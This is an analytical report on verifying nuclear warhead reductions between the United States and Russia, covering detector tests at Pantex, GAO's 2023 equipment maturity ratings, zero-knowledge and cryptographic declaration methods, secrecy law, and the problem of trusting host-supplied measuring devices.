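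The experiment had little political effect at first. That September the two governments took cruise missiles off the START agenda. Cochran told General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that Moscow seemed ready to remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships if Washington did the same. Powell rejected the idea in December, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. Less than two years later President Bush withdrew the American weapons anyway, without verification, which suggests that the lack of a verification method was never the main obstacle.

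### Telling warheads apart at Pantex

Around the time of the 1997 Helsinki summit, the US Energy Department tested whether detectors could do more than find weapon materials. According to Fuller, a review committee chose several teams to try their instruments at Pantex on more than 30 complete warheads and warhead components. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) describes what is probably the same campaign and lists three systems. Two recorded gamma rays, one with a simple sodium iodide detector and the other with a high-purity germanium detector. The third looked for neutrons and gamma rays that arrived in related patterns.

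The teams could clearly distinguish all five types of warhead they examined. They could also distinguish two types of secondary, the second stage of a thermonuclear weapon, although they had little data on these. They examined seven types of pit and could easily distinguish all except two very similar ones made entirely of plutonium. Sandia's system, which compared each reading with a library of American warheads, was quick and effective enough to convince specialists that templates were worth pursuing. In 2023 GAO reported that a later Sandia template system was still only at medium maturity.

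The failure to distinguish two types of pit would matter most under a treaty that set different limits for different weapons. If inspectors only wanted to know whether an object was a genuine pit, confusing two genuine types would do little harm.

Individual warheads of the same type were very difficult to tell apart, because factories build them to such tight tolerances. One team found evidence that traces of less common isotopes might distinguish them, but it would have needed many more samples to be sure. Without such a method, a detector cannot show that the warhead entering a dismantlement plant is the one inspectors saw at a missile base. A host could also present the same warhead twice, so inspectors would still need tags, seals and an unbroken watch over each container.

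Thirty items are also too few to show how often a template would give the wrong result. A system that wrongly rejected 1 percent of genuine warheads would still have about a 74 percent chance of checking 30 of them without an error. Across the official American stockpile of 3,748 warheads in 2023, it would produce about 37 false alarms, each of which could look like cheating. Loosening the match would reduce the false alarms but make a good fake more likely to pass. Tewell similarly says that engineers need a large population of both matching and non-matching items to find out how tight the comparison can be.

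### Friendly inspectors and hostile ones

By inspecting its own plants, a government can learn a lot about which secrets an inspection would expose. During Field Test 34, classification specialists attended every inspection and recorded each secret that came into view, so the agency did not have to rely on the inspectors, who noticed only 56 percent of the classified items on average. The agency blamed the inspectors' limited skill rather than the procedures. A foreign government could send better-qualified inspectors, and its laboratories could study their photographs and dust samples for years.

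Tests of this kind are a less reliable guide to catching cheats. The 1967 inspectors examined American weapons shortly after a refresher course on American weapon design. Soviet officers would have known much less about the weapons, although their intelligence services might have helped them. If Americans could not recognise the fakes from outside, a Soviet team is unlikely to have done much better, so the poor results at low access probably indicate that real inspections with similar access would also have done poorly.

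The good results should be treated with more caution. At Pantex in 1997, the teams measured American weapons of known types, and Fuller's account does not mention anyone building a dummy to fool the detectors. Field Test 34 included dummies, but the planners deliberately made most of them detectable. The agency also left out any harassment of the inspectors and described its laboratory tricks as relatively unsophisticated. A hostile host might delay inspectors, dispute their readings or design a fake to fool the exact instrument they planned to use.

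The 1967 test was in some respects harder for inspectors than a real inspection might be. They had to work around the plants' normal production, sometimes did steps out of order, and had to use unreliable scales. They also improved with practice, as a permanent inspectorate would have time to do. One group averaged 26 minutes per weapon on its first batch and 16 on its second.

Russian and American specialists later held mock inspections of real, classified warhead items in each other's countries, using detectors with information barriers. Fuller mentions these as part of the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. They did use foreign inspectors, but the inspectors and their hosts were research partners who had worked on the methods together. In 1969, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended a more cautious first step. It wanted Americans to rehearse again in the actual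 plant, with the types of weapon to be destroyed, before any foreign inspectors were let in, because Field Test 34 had shown that planners could not foresee every problem.

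## How ready the measuring equipment is

American and Russian specialists had tried detectors with information barriers on real warhead items, but technical problems remained in 2010. That year Fuller, who had run nonproliferation programmes at an American national laboratory, called studies of how to protect classified information during a measurement "well advanced" in both countries. He thought specialists could solve the remaining problems "with some additional work".

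In the same article, however, Fuller wrote that very few devices had got past the prototype stage. Very few had undergone a rigorous independent review or a study of how someone might fool them, and even fewer had been through any country's certification process. These remarks are consistent, since engineers can understand a problem well without having solved it. But he also wrote that demonstrating a reliable way for inspectors to authenticate a measuring system would be "a breakthrough", which suggests that more than some additional work was needed.

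The best public source on how far the work had progressed since then is the review that GAO published in September 2023. Its auditors read 38 studies and interviewed 43 people, 35 of whom were government officials or laboratory staff. The findings therefore mostly reflect the views of people who fund, build or would use the equipment.

### What the American plan contained

In March 2021 the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Congress a plan that sorted verification technologies into three groups. "Baseline" equipment is similar to what inspectors used under New START. It can confirm that an object is not nuclear, and the plan would extend its use to storage sites. "Additional" equipment would confirm that an object is a nuclear weapon, mostly by recording the radiation the weapon gives off. "Stretch" equipment would send neutrons or X-rays into the weapon to learn more about its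 materials and layout.

The agency rates each technology from one to nine. GAO calls ratings of one to three low, four to six medium, and seven to nine high. The main ratings as of July 2023 are listed below.

| Equipment | Group | What it does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron detector, commercial gamma-ray detector, seals | Baseline | Confirm that an object is not nuclear; reveal tampering | Generally high |
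| Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS) | Additional | Compares an object's gamma rays with a template | Medium |
| Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium Mass Attribute Measurement System | Additional | Checks whether gamma rays and neutrons pass agreed thresholds | Low |
| Portable Isotopic Neutron Spectroscopy | Additional | Sends in neutrons to find the elements in explosives | High |
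| Neutron Ratio Meter | Additional | Checks that the explosives are gone after dismantlement | Medium |
| Active neutron measurement and imaging | Stretch | Examines a weapon's contents in more detail | Low |

So by 2023 the agency had mature equipment for showing that an object was not nuclear and for finding explosives, but not for confirming that an object was a warhead.

The explosives detectors would still be useful, because the United States considers a warhead dismantled once staff have separated the explosives from the nuclear material. The Neutron Ratio Meter relies on the light atoms in explosives, which slow neutrons down. If the ratio of slow to fast neutrons drops noticeably after dismantlement, the explosives are probably gone. But a host could put explosives around a lump of plutonium that was never a weapon and then remove them in front of the inspectors.

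The mass system may have a low rating largely because it has to measure highly enriched uranium as well as plutonium. The Mayak prototype had measured plutonium mass behind an information barrier about two decades earlier.

Officials told GAO that the equipment's ability to protect design secrets was still "nascent". Fuller had used the phrase "well advanced" 13 years earlier, but he was describing studies rather than equipment. 3G-TRIS keeps its templates encrypted, and the host holds the key. The agency was also developing a separate information barrier that could work with different detectors.

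The agency made all these ratings as rough estimates to give Congress a general picture, and it did not formally assess each device. It had not chosen specific devices for the stretch group, which might need another five to ten years of research, according to the plan's estimate.

### After the 2023 review

Officials expected some of the additional equipment to be mature enough by 2025 for negotiators to propose it in talks on a successor to New START. They planned an exercise with several laboratories for late 2024 to test how ready the equipment was and to do further checks that it was safe to use near a weapon. It is unclear whether the exercise took place or whether any of the devices met the 2025 target.

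Later budget documents suggest that the agency was still preparing a site for this kind of testing. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) includes the goal of completing a "significant refurbishment" of a test facility for warhead monitoring at Pantex. The FY 2027 edition, which covers the year that began in October 2026, repeats the goal word for word, so the department apparently did not expect to finish the work in fiscal 2026. The plans at least show that the US government had not given up on the research after New START expired.

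### American spending from 2017 to 2022

Two offices of the National Nuclear Security Administration fund this work. The research and development office develops an idea up to a first prototype, and the arms control office then refines it for practical use. GAO obtained figures for their spending on arms control verification projects, shown here in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Research and development office | Arms control office | Total |
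|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| 2018 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| 2019 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 2020 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| 2022 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 23.7 |

The total for the six years is about $70 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Congress gave the research office $768 million and the arms control office $231 million for 2023. Even in 2022, verification projects came to only a little over 2 percent of those 2023 budgets.

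The research office spent nothing on verification projects in fiscal 2020, which ran from October 2019 to September 2020. In August 2020, Billingslea was demanding that Russia accept a framework covering every warhead it owned, and he offered the freeze two weeks into the next fiscal year. The United States made its most ambitious request for warhead checks in decades just after the year it spent the least on developing them, a total of $4 million. That was less than half of what it had spent in 1998 on joint work with the Russian laboratories alone, even before adjusting for inflation.

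The fall in spending did not cause the 2020 talks to fail. Russia refused to have any monitors at its plants, and extra money in 2019 would not have produced a finished device by the following autumn. Part of the fall may simply reflect the end of a long series of safety tests on stockpile weapons at Pantex in 2018. Still, a government that had been planning for years to count Russian warheads would probably not have let its early-stage research stop. The demand for checks in 2020 looks more like a sudden decision by the negotiating team than a long-term policy.

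### Research without a treaty to work towards

Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration say they must wait for negotiators before finishing a device. But State Department officials told GAO that the equipment's readiness would influence what they might propose in negotiations, so the engineers and negotiators may be waiting for each other.

For a template system, engineers would need to know whether inspectors will measure a bare warhead or one in a container, since a container changes the radiation that reaches the detector. They would also need to know how long a measurement may take and how many false alarms the two governments will tolerate. But negotiators have little reason to spend months arguing for a measurement that no certified device can make.

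Engineers can make considerable progress without a treaty by testing equipment against a hypothetical one. In 2021 the laboratories tried out the baseline equipment in scenarios resembling treaty inspections, and the agency concluded that it was ready. Negotiators can also agree on a measurement before anyone has worked out the details. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987 but settled the rules for handling its neutron detectors only two years later. Neutron counters were already familiar instruments, which helped.

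The lack of a treaty therefore explains quite well why a good prototype never becomes a certified inspection device, but not why the mass system was still immature or why work on information security was still at an early stage. With funding, engineers could have made much more progress on both before they needed to know a treaty's exact terms.

It probably did not help that nobody outside the National Nuclear Security Administration was telling it what equipment to build. GAO found that ideas for new equipment usually started within the agency, which then informed the State Department and others. The agency consulted them on its plan but set its own priorities and timetable.

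The departments that would have used the equipment also disagreed about whether they needed it. State Department officials expected a successor to New START to rely on the same kinds of measures as before, without more advanced technology. Defense Department officials also expected to keep those measures, but thought checking stored warheads would require additional techniques and more advanced equipment. Both departments were working toward an official American goal of covering all nuclear weapons, including stored ones.

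Who was right depends on what a treaty would limit. With a single cap on all warheads, inspectors could count the containers that the host declares full and use simple detectors to check that the others are empty. This would fit the State Department's view, since a host gains little by declaring fakes. A separate limit on nonstrategic warheads would be much harder to check. Russia probably stores many of them alongside strategic ones, and according to two of the studies GAO reviewed, inspectors might have to measure secret design features to tell them apart. That is one of the jobs the agency had in mind for the stretch group.

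### Zero-knowledge experiments

Some university physicists have tried to do without the electronic information barrier because it is hard to prove that a computer has no hidden functions. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. In such a proof, one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that an object matches a genuine warhead.

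*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of one version at Princeton. A beam of fast neutrons passed through an object into tubes of gel behind it. The gel contained tiny liquid droplets, which can turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Normally the pattern of bubbles would form a crude picture of the object's insides. To prevent this, the host exposes the tubes to neutrons beforehand, so that they already contain the reverse of the picture.

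Suppose a tube with nothing in front of it would end up with 1,200 bubbles, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for only 500. The host secretly puts 700 bubbles in the tube before the inspection. When the inspectors measure a genuine warhead, the total comes to about 1,200 in every tube, so they learn nothing about the design. If a fake lets through enough neutrons for 650 bubbles, the total is 1,350. The inspectors can detect the fake because the extra 150 bubbles are well above the random variation in a count of 1,200, which is only about 35.

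A host could try to cheat by preparing the tubes to match its fakes. The inspectors therefore randomly assign the sets of tubes to the objects, one of which is a reference warhead they trust. Suppose there are nine fakes and one reference. The host has to prepare nine sets for the fakes and one for the reference, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors assign the reference set to the reference warhead. If a mismatch would go unnoticed 10 percent of the time, the host's overall chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. Repeating the test reduces that chance.

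The actual experiment was much simpler. The team placed arrangements of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood and measured them from one direction with neutrons of one energy. The matching arrangement gave the expected flat result, and three of the four fakes were unmistakable. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result odd enough to arouse suspicion, but a genuine object would look that odd about once in 77 tests. The team wrote that it still needed to try other neutron energies, higher bubble counts and real nuclear materials.

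A more basic weakness is that fast neutrons pass through different isotopes of the same element in much the same way, so a host might be able to build a fake out of carefully chosen substitutes. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes a method developed at MIT to deal with this.

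Each isotope absorbs and re-emits gamma rays at its own particular energies. The MIT team sent a beam of gamma rays through the object and onto a foil, with detectors that picked up gamma rays only from the foil. The more uranium-238 the object contains, the fewer gamma rays at that isotope's energies reach the foil, and the fewer the foil's uranium-238 gives off. The signal's strength depends on both the object and the foil, and only the host knows how much of each isotope is in the foil. Inspectors can therefore compare two objects but should not be able to work out what either contains.

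The team used plates of depleted uranium between slabs of plastic as stand-ins for warheads, with the plastic representing the explosives. It made fakes by replacing some or all of the uranium with lead, and set an alarm threshold at three standard deviations from the genuine reading. All three measurements of fakes with no uranium differed from that reading by about eight standard deviations or more, and a fake with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. A repeat measurement of a genuine object differed by 1.7, mainly because the beam had changed slightly from one day to the next. Measuring each object took about an hour.

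A real warhead would take far longer with the same equipment, because it is thicker and the signals from weapon materials are weaker. The paper's figures imply that the hardest design considered, which contained plutonium and depleted uranium, would need more than a year of continuous measurement. The team calculated that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million, with a beam 200 times as strong and ten times as many detectors, could cut this to about five hours for each viewing angle. A uranium design would take 15 to 20 minutes. The paper's conclusion that such a facility could verify a warhead in under an hour therefore applies only to the easier designs.

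The method is also not truly zero-knowledge, as Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge, because the inspectors see the full spectrum of the foil. They might be able to calculate how much of an isotope the object contains by combining several peaks. The host could prevent this by putting extra plates of unknown thickness in the beam, so that the inspectors could calculate only an upper limit. The team did not test this protection because it left the plates out of its experiment to get a stronger signal.

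Weapons laboratories would have to decide whether the method protects their secrets and check that it is safe to use on a real warhead, which contains explosives and electronics. The team estimated that an hour in the beam gave its thinner stand-in for a warhead a radiation dose of about 30 gray, several times what would kill a person.

Another MIT proposal uses slower neutrons. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) tested it with computer simulations and notes that the effect of small differences between genuine objects still needs study. Such differences also matter for the Princeton method, since the bubbles would reveal any difference between a genuine warhead and the reference. The 1997 measurements at Pantex are somewhat reassuring, because warheads of the same type were very hard to tell apart.

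No published experiment has tested any of these methods on a warhead. Their closest equivalents in the American plan are the active neutron techniques in the stretch group, which the agency still rated low in 2023.

### Cryptographic declarations

Another line of research, which needs no radiation detector, concerns the list of warheads that the host declares. The basic idea, which Fuller says JASON suggested in 1990, is that each side could hand over an encrypted list of its weapons and reveal selected entries later. Fuller complained in 2010 that the idea had "never received the attention and rigor it deserves".

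*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) presents a working version that Perry built with Daniil Zhukov. Whenever the owner moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it adds an entry to that warhead's "passport" recording the time, the place, the warhead's status and the people responsible. The owner keeps the entry secret but immediately sends the other side a short code calculated from it. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the entry, and the owner cannot later produce a different entry that fits the same code.

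The owner sends each code with a mathematical proof that the hidden entry obeys the treaty's rules, such as one limiting dismantlement to certain sites. Every entry also contains the previous entry's code, so the owner cannot change a warhead's history without being detected. At agreed intervals, the other side picks some codes and asks to see part of the entries behind them. For example, Russia could pick a code it received months earlier and ask where the warhead was and what was happening to it. The United States would reveal that it was at Pantex for maintenance, and Russia could confirm that this matches the code. The rest of the entry would stay secret.

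The codes combine an American and a Russian mathematical standard and stay secure as long as either one does, so neither government has to trust the other's standard.

The computing is well within a government's means. After about four minutes of preparation, a rented server takes about 33 minutes to create a proof, which can be checked in a fraction of a second. Handling 10,000 updates a day, far more than either arsenal is likely to need, would require about 260 such servers. Thirty years of codes and revealed entries at that rate would take up about 22 gigabytes.

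This software is closer to use than the zero-knowledge experiments, although it has run only on invented records. The developers consulted retired officials who knew the American and Russian warhead databases, and showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023. The two governments would still have to agree on the rules and connect the system to their secret databases.

Immature technology is a poor explanation for why past treaties did not include encrypted declarations. Efficient proofs of the kind Perry uses became practical only around 2013, but by the 1980s cryptographers had worked out the simpler method of committing to a list and revealing parts of it later. The two governments could have used this method for the stockpile figures they discussed in 1995, without putting any equipment near a weapon.

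The system can check whether entries are consistent, but its main limitation is that it cannot check whether they are true. Perry argues that both governments have good reason to keep accurate records, since a mistake could mean losing track of a nuclear weapon. That is a good reason to expect few careless errors, but a government that wanted to hide 50 warheads could keep accurate records of them in a separate database.

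Short-notice inspections would make it riskier to leave warheads out of the declaration. The host would have to produce an entry for every warhead inspectors found in a bunker, and it could not invent one on the spot because the other side would already hold the codes. The paper acknowledges that the system would have to work alongside inspections, although its abstract describes tracking without intrusive ones. Even with inspections, the system would have no record of warheads at an undeclared site.

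## Secrecy law and permission to measure a warhead

The officials who guard nuclear secrets must agree before anyone can put a detector beside a warhead or copy entries from a secret database into an encrypted declaration. Their powers come mainly from the Atomic Energy Act in the United States and a 1993 law on state secrets in Russia. Both laws strictly protect warhead secrets but also let the president share secrets with another country.

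### What American law protects

Restricted Data, the category for weapon design and nuclear material production, is secret from the start, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data stays secret until the Energy Department decides that publishing it would carry no "undue risk to the common defense and security". These rules are in *The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code. Other countries may receive Restricted Data only by the routes that Congress has listed.

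A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, covers the military use of weapons, including how many there are and where they are kept. The name is confusing because the information is still secret. The Energy and Defense Departments jointly move information into this category from the stricter one so that the armed forces can protect it like other military secrets. Both departments must agree before anyone publishes it, and the president settles disagreements. While it remains secret, another country can receive it only under an "agreement for cooperation", a formal agreement between the two governments on sharing nuclear information.

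A treaty that used no detectors could still run into secrecy law. The United States would need an agreement for cooperation to give Russia an unpublished list of warheads and their bunkers, just as it would to hand over a gamma-ray spectrum. Bukharin and Luongo add that the dates and times of American warhead movements are secret under ordinary security rules, so inspectors who followed a sealed container to Pantex would learn classified information.

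### The route Congress opened in 1994

Until October 1994 the United States had no legal way to give Russia secret information about warheads. According to the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* and the sections that follow it, the president could share civilian nuclear information with other countries, but not weapon design. He could share military plans and weapon information only with countries making "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security", a condition that allies could meet but Russia could not. The Bush administration therefore had good reason to worry in 1992 that warhead inspections might conflict with the Atomic Energy Act.

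In October 1992 Congress allowed the president to publish secret stockpile data if the United States and the former Soviet states reached a reciprocal agreement to do so, but they never reached one. On 5 October 1994 Congress replaced that clause with a broader one, which allowed the president to let the Energy Department give "another nation" the Restricted Data needed to verify a treaty or keep account of warheads and weapon materials. The Defense Department could share Formerly Restricted Data on the same terms.

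The 1994 provision drops the condition about mutual defence. It does not name Russia, but Congress passed it while American and Russian officials were discussing warhead transparency. Under the U.S. Code, the president must find that sharing the information would promote the security of both countries and would not create an unreasonable risk. The two governments must also conclude an agreement for cooperation in which the recipient gives a guarantee covering any Restricted Data it receives.

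The two governments tried to negotiate such an agreement in 1994 and 1995, but Russia broke off the talks. Bukharin and Luongo wrote in 1999 that they had still not concluded one, and there is no sign that they did so later. American law was therefore an obstacle until October 1994. After that, Washington had the authority but could not use it unless Russia signed an agreement.

In December 1994 the American energy secretary and the Russian atomic energy minister signed a more modest agreement, on the *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994), which was the basis of the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. It allowed specialists to exchange only unclassified information. If either side marked an item "sensitive", the other had to limit how many people saw it and could not pass it to a third country without consent.

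The mock inspections of real, classified warhead items that Fuller describes took place under this exchange. Unless the two governments had relaxed the rule by then, the agreement still barred the specialists from sharing secrets. Information barriers on the detectors allowed them to measure the items anyway. This is good evidence that a measurement can comply with secrecy law, although neither government was relying on the results.

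Bukharin and Luongo likewise thought that information barriers, together with covers over equipment that could reveal secrets, would allow mostly unclassified inspections. But they expected classified inspections to give much more confidence, and possibly to be simpler and cheaper. The United States and Russia already knew how to design warheads, so they had little to lose by discussing general principles. Even under an agreement for cooperation, though, the United States would not want to reveal how it got more explosive power out of a given weight than Russia did, or how vulnerable its warheads were to a nearby nuclear explosion.

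### Russian state secrets

Russia's Law on State Secrets (1993), as amended up to 2007, covers the development, production, storage and disposal of nuclear munitions, their components and the materials in them. Its definition of what can carry a secret includes "physical fields" in which secret information appears as signals. On a plain reading, these would include the radiation around a warhead.

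The more detailed list of secrets in *Russian Presidential Edict No. 1203* (1995) supports this interpretation. It includes the isotope composition and nuclear characteristics of weapons, which are what a gamma-ray detector measures. A Russian official would probably have to treat the raw spectrum as a state secret even before anyone analyzed it. Fuller writes that any host would consider such a spectrum classified.

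Russian law provides ways to share these secrets. The president can conclude treaties with another state on jointly using and protecting them, and the government can decide to transfer the documents or objects that contain them. Under the 1995 list, a military facility's location and readiness are secret only if Russia's treaty commitments do not cover the facility. The entry on nuclear munitions and their storage has no such treaty exception. Russia could therefore identify a missile base under START I without departing from the list, but it would need a separate decision to reveal how many warheads were in a nearby bunker.

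It is harder to know how much these texts matter in practice. In 1989, before either of them existed, Gorbachev overruled the head of a weapons laboratory to allow the Black Sea measurement. In the late 1990s, the Russian government reportedly decided to keep its warhead assembly plants out of all cooperation with the United States. Bukharin and Luongo also mention outdated classification guidelines and poor coordination between ministries. Edict 1203 gives five bodies authority over information about nuclear munitions, including the atomic energy and defence ministries and the president's own security service.

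### Article I and inspectors from other countries

The United States and Russia also have obligations under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the five recognised nuclear powers promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. A design secret that is harmless in Russian hands could greatly help a country trying to build its first bomb.

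Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit the United States and Russia from showing each other how a warhead works, because both already have nuclear weapons. It therefore cannot explain why their bilateral treaties left out warhead checks. It matters much more for inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, as in the Trilateral Initiative, and for any future treaty among many countries. Even then, it does not prohibit a citizen of a non-nuclear state from inspecting a warhead, as long as the inspector learns nothing useful for making one.

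The Atomic Weapons Establishment, Britain's weapons laboratory, faced this problem when it studied how to verify such a treaty. *Confidence, Security and Verification* (2000) concluded that radiation measurements can reveal a good deal about a simple plutonium warhead but become less accurate as designs grow more complex, as in a two-stage thermonuclear weapon. Because many designs exist and governments are unlikely to explain them fully, the laboratory's scientists doubted that radiation measurements alone could authenticate a warhead. They wanted the treaty's members to understand the relevant designs or radiation signatures before it took effect, but they also wanted information barriers to keep design secrets within a "trusted" community. If non-nuclear states joined, some members would have to accept conclusions from evidence they were not allowed to see. The published study itself omits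 some details because they might help a country build a bomb.

### What a device must pass before it can stand beside a warhead

Even when a measurement's result is cleared for release, the host still has to be sure that a spark, an electrical fault or a radio signal from the detector cannot affect the warhead's explosives, detonators or electronics. A passive detector adds little or no radiation, but if a device sends in neutrons or X-rays, the host also has to calculate the dose to the electronics, the nuclear material and the staff.

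The host then has to check whether a detector could leak its readings through a radio signal, a power cable or data left in its memory. According to Fuller, the host's certifiers might also insist that a device never leave the country after measuring a warhead.

Even a device that shows only a red or green light needs review, because the timing of the light can reveal information about the warhead. If the light comes on as soon as the device has counted 10,000 neutrons, and that takes 100 seconds, anyone timing it can calculate that the detector is registering 100 neutrons a second, which is a clue to how much plutonium is inside. The device should therefore run for a fixed time.

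Repeated yes-or-no answers could also reveal a warhead's plutonium mass. If inspectors could reset the device's threshold between measurements, they could test whether the warhead contained more than four kilograms, then more than two or six, halving the remaining range each time. Starting from a range of eight kilograms, ten perfectly accurate answers would give the mass to within about eight grams. The certifiers therefore have to approve both what the device can display and who can change its settings.

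American authorities have approved devices for use near their own weapons. By the late 1990s, Bukharin and Luongo report, Pantex was using a gamma-ray template system, mainly on plutonium pits, and the Oak Ridge plant was using another to track uranium secondaries. Specialists who measured warheads at Pantex around 1997 found that, within limits, they could probe complete warheads with neutron sources in a way safety officials could approve. From 2011 to 2018, several laboratories ran two further campaigns there to test whether measuring devices were safe to use on stockpile weapons.

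Several officials and laboratory staff told GAO that it would be hard to persuade Russia that a measurement would not damage sensitive parts and make a warhead unsafe. Laboratory staff said they had learned this from the Pantex campaigns. They had needed extensive tests to satisfy themselves that measurements were safe even for American weapons, whose designs they knew.

American engineers could not run the same tests for a Russian warhead, because Russia would not tell them which explosives and electronics it contained. Russian specialists would have to test an American device themselves or build their own. Bukharin and Luongo believed that Russian dismantlement plants did not routinely use radiation templates, so the Russian specialists may also have had less experience to draw on.

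The Soviet Union accepted American neutron counters under the INF Treaty, but only for use outside a missile canister. Neither country has certified a more complex device for treaty inspections of the other's warheads.

### How much secrecy explains

Governments can relax secrecy when they want to, as the changes of 1992 and 1994 and several published stockpile figures show. According to the National Academies, the figures that the United States published in June 1994 included the size of its stockpile in each year from 1945 to 1961 and the stockpile's total explosive power in each year up to 1994. In 1998 Britain announced that it would keep fewer than 200 operationally available warheads. The State Department later published an American total of 3,750 warheads as of September 2020, according to GAO.

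The National Academies found no persuasive security reason for any of the five recognised nuclear powers to keep its total number of warheads secret. They were more concerned about revealing locations, since an enemy who knew where every warhead was might be tempted to strike first. They did not think this danger applied to the United States and Russia, because both have submarines at sea that an enemy cannot target and Russia also has mobile missiles. A country with a smaller or less well hidden arsenal has more reason to worry.

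The one drawback the Academies saw in publishing American figures unilaterally was that the United States would lose bargaining leverage if Russia did not respond. That is a reason to keep a figure secret until the other side offers something in return, whether or not the figure is dangerous.

Information barriers weaken the case against measuring warheads but do not remove it. If a genuine warhead fails to match its template, the host may know from its own secret data that a harmless manufacturing difference caused the mismatch. Fuller points out that the host might not be able to explain this to the inspectors without revealing a design feature. An innocent host could then appear to be cheating and be unable to prove otherwise.

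Barriers also don't hide what inspectors see on their way to the device. In Field Test 34, inspectors learned secrets from empty containers and an antenna. Laboratory staff told GAO that they doubted either country would ever let the other's inspectors into its weapons research and production facilities, whether or not they measured a warhead there.

Defenders of the secrecy explanation can reply that the power to change a rule makes little difference if the officials who must approve the change have no reason to approve it. An official who approves a disclosure may be blamed if it leads to a leak, but gains nothing personally if a treaty succeeds.

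There is good evidence that security officials had this kind of influence in Russia, where they resisted the 1995 talks and interrupted the laboratory contracts in 1998. Russia's state secrets law makes officials personally responsible for their decisions on what to classify. The claim about incentives also has some support, since American money gave the weapon designers a reason to cooperate but did not ease the security services' fears.

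The reply is less convincing for the United States. American law does give the approving departments the narrow task of judging whether publishing military information about warheads would create an unreasonable risk. Only the president, when sharing secrets with another country, must also find that sharing them would promote security. Yet in 1995 the US government proposed a confidential exchange of its warhead and material totals, so its security officials had presumably accepted at least the offer.

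Fear of blame has the least evidence behind it. No published account identifies an American or Russian official who refused a measurement for that reason. Officials may simply have thought the secrets were worth protecting. Given what American weapons scientists reportedly learned from the Black Sea measurement, a Russian security officer had reason to object to a second one even if he was not worried about his career.

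## Why neither side trusts the other's measuring equipment

Once security officials have approved a measurement, the two governments still have to decide whose detector to use. Under the INF Treaty and START I, inspectors brought their own detectors. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, expected future treaties to rely on the host country's equipment instead. An inspector has much less reason to trust a result from a detector that the other side provided.

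### Who examines the device last

A detector that measures a warhead records a classified spectrum. The host keeps the detector because inspectors who took it home might recover the spectrum from a memory chip. A Los Alamos paper, *Research Agenda for Nontrad Auth in AC* (2010), assumes that inspectors may never analyse any component that has recorded classified information. It also assumes that the host's staff will handle the device while inspectors watch and give instructions.

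The host also wants to examine the device in private before it goes near a warhead, in case it contains a hidden transmitter. But during that examination, the host's technicians could add a circuit that turns the lamp green on command. The inspectors would then want their own private check, after which the host would worry about what they had done to the device. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, expect both sides to insist on the last private inspection. Only one side can have it, and it will probably be the host, because the host controls the warhead, the building and the guards.

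In Field Test 34, inspectors who relied on the host's instruments caught fewer than 4 percent of the falsified measurements, even though they could see the numbers. An information barrier would hide the numbers and show inspectors only a lamp.

American officials recognised early on that measuring equipment must protect the host's design information and give the inspector a result they can rely on. The joint working group of the Defense and Energy Departments set these as its two basic requirements at a workshop in Albuquerque in February 1999. *The Functional Requirements and Design Basis for Information Barriers* (Fuller, 2012) summarises the workshop.

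Fuller's 2010 article describes a fairly mild version of the group's "host supply" rule, in which the two countries develop and build the equipment together and jointly lock it up once it is in service. Fuller already considered authentication the major unresolved issue, and he warned that it would become even more critical if the host's certifiers insisted on having the device to themselves beforehand and keeping it afterwards.

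Engineers had worked mainly on the host's half of the problem, keeping the equipment from leaking secrets. Karpius and Williams (1999), in *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware*, complained that most earlier systems had treated authentication "as an afterthought" and had run into serious practical problems as a result. This neglect is understandable, because a laboratory whose device leaked secrets could not have tested it on an American weapon, whereas no foreign inspector was waiting to be convinced.

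### What an inspector can check

Sandia tried to give inspectors a better way to check for tampering in two devices, one for attributes and one for templates. Each has a computer sealed in a steel case. An inspector can scan the case with eddy currents, which are small electric currents that a magnetic probe sets up in metal. The scan takes about ten minutes, and comparing it with an earlier one can reveal a repaired hole that the eye would miss. Sandia tested the scanner on a canister after technicians had drilled holes in it, some only a sixteenth of an inch wide, and then plugged or welded them.

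To check the software, the inspector types in a secret key. The device uses the key and its own software to calculate a short code, which must match the code from an identical device that the inspector knows to be good. If anyone has changed the software, the codes will almost certainly differ. But the suspect device does the calculation, so altered hardware could keep a clean copy of the software for calculating the code and run something else during the measurement.

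Inspectors could also test the device by measuring an object whose contents they already know, but MacArthur and his colleagues considered this difficult for warheads. The object would have to contain kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the measurement would have to take place in the host's building. They found it hard to imagine how inspectors could put such an object into the device without the host knowing which one it was. A host with a concealed switch would then leave it off during the test.

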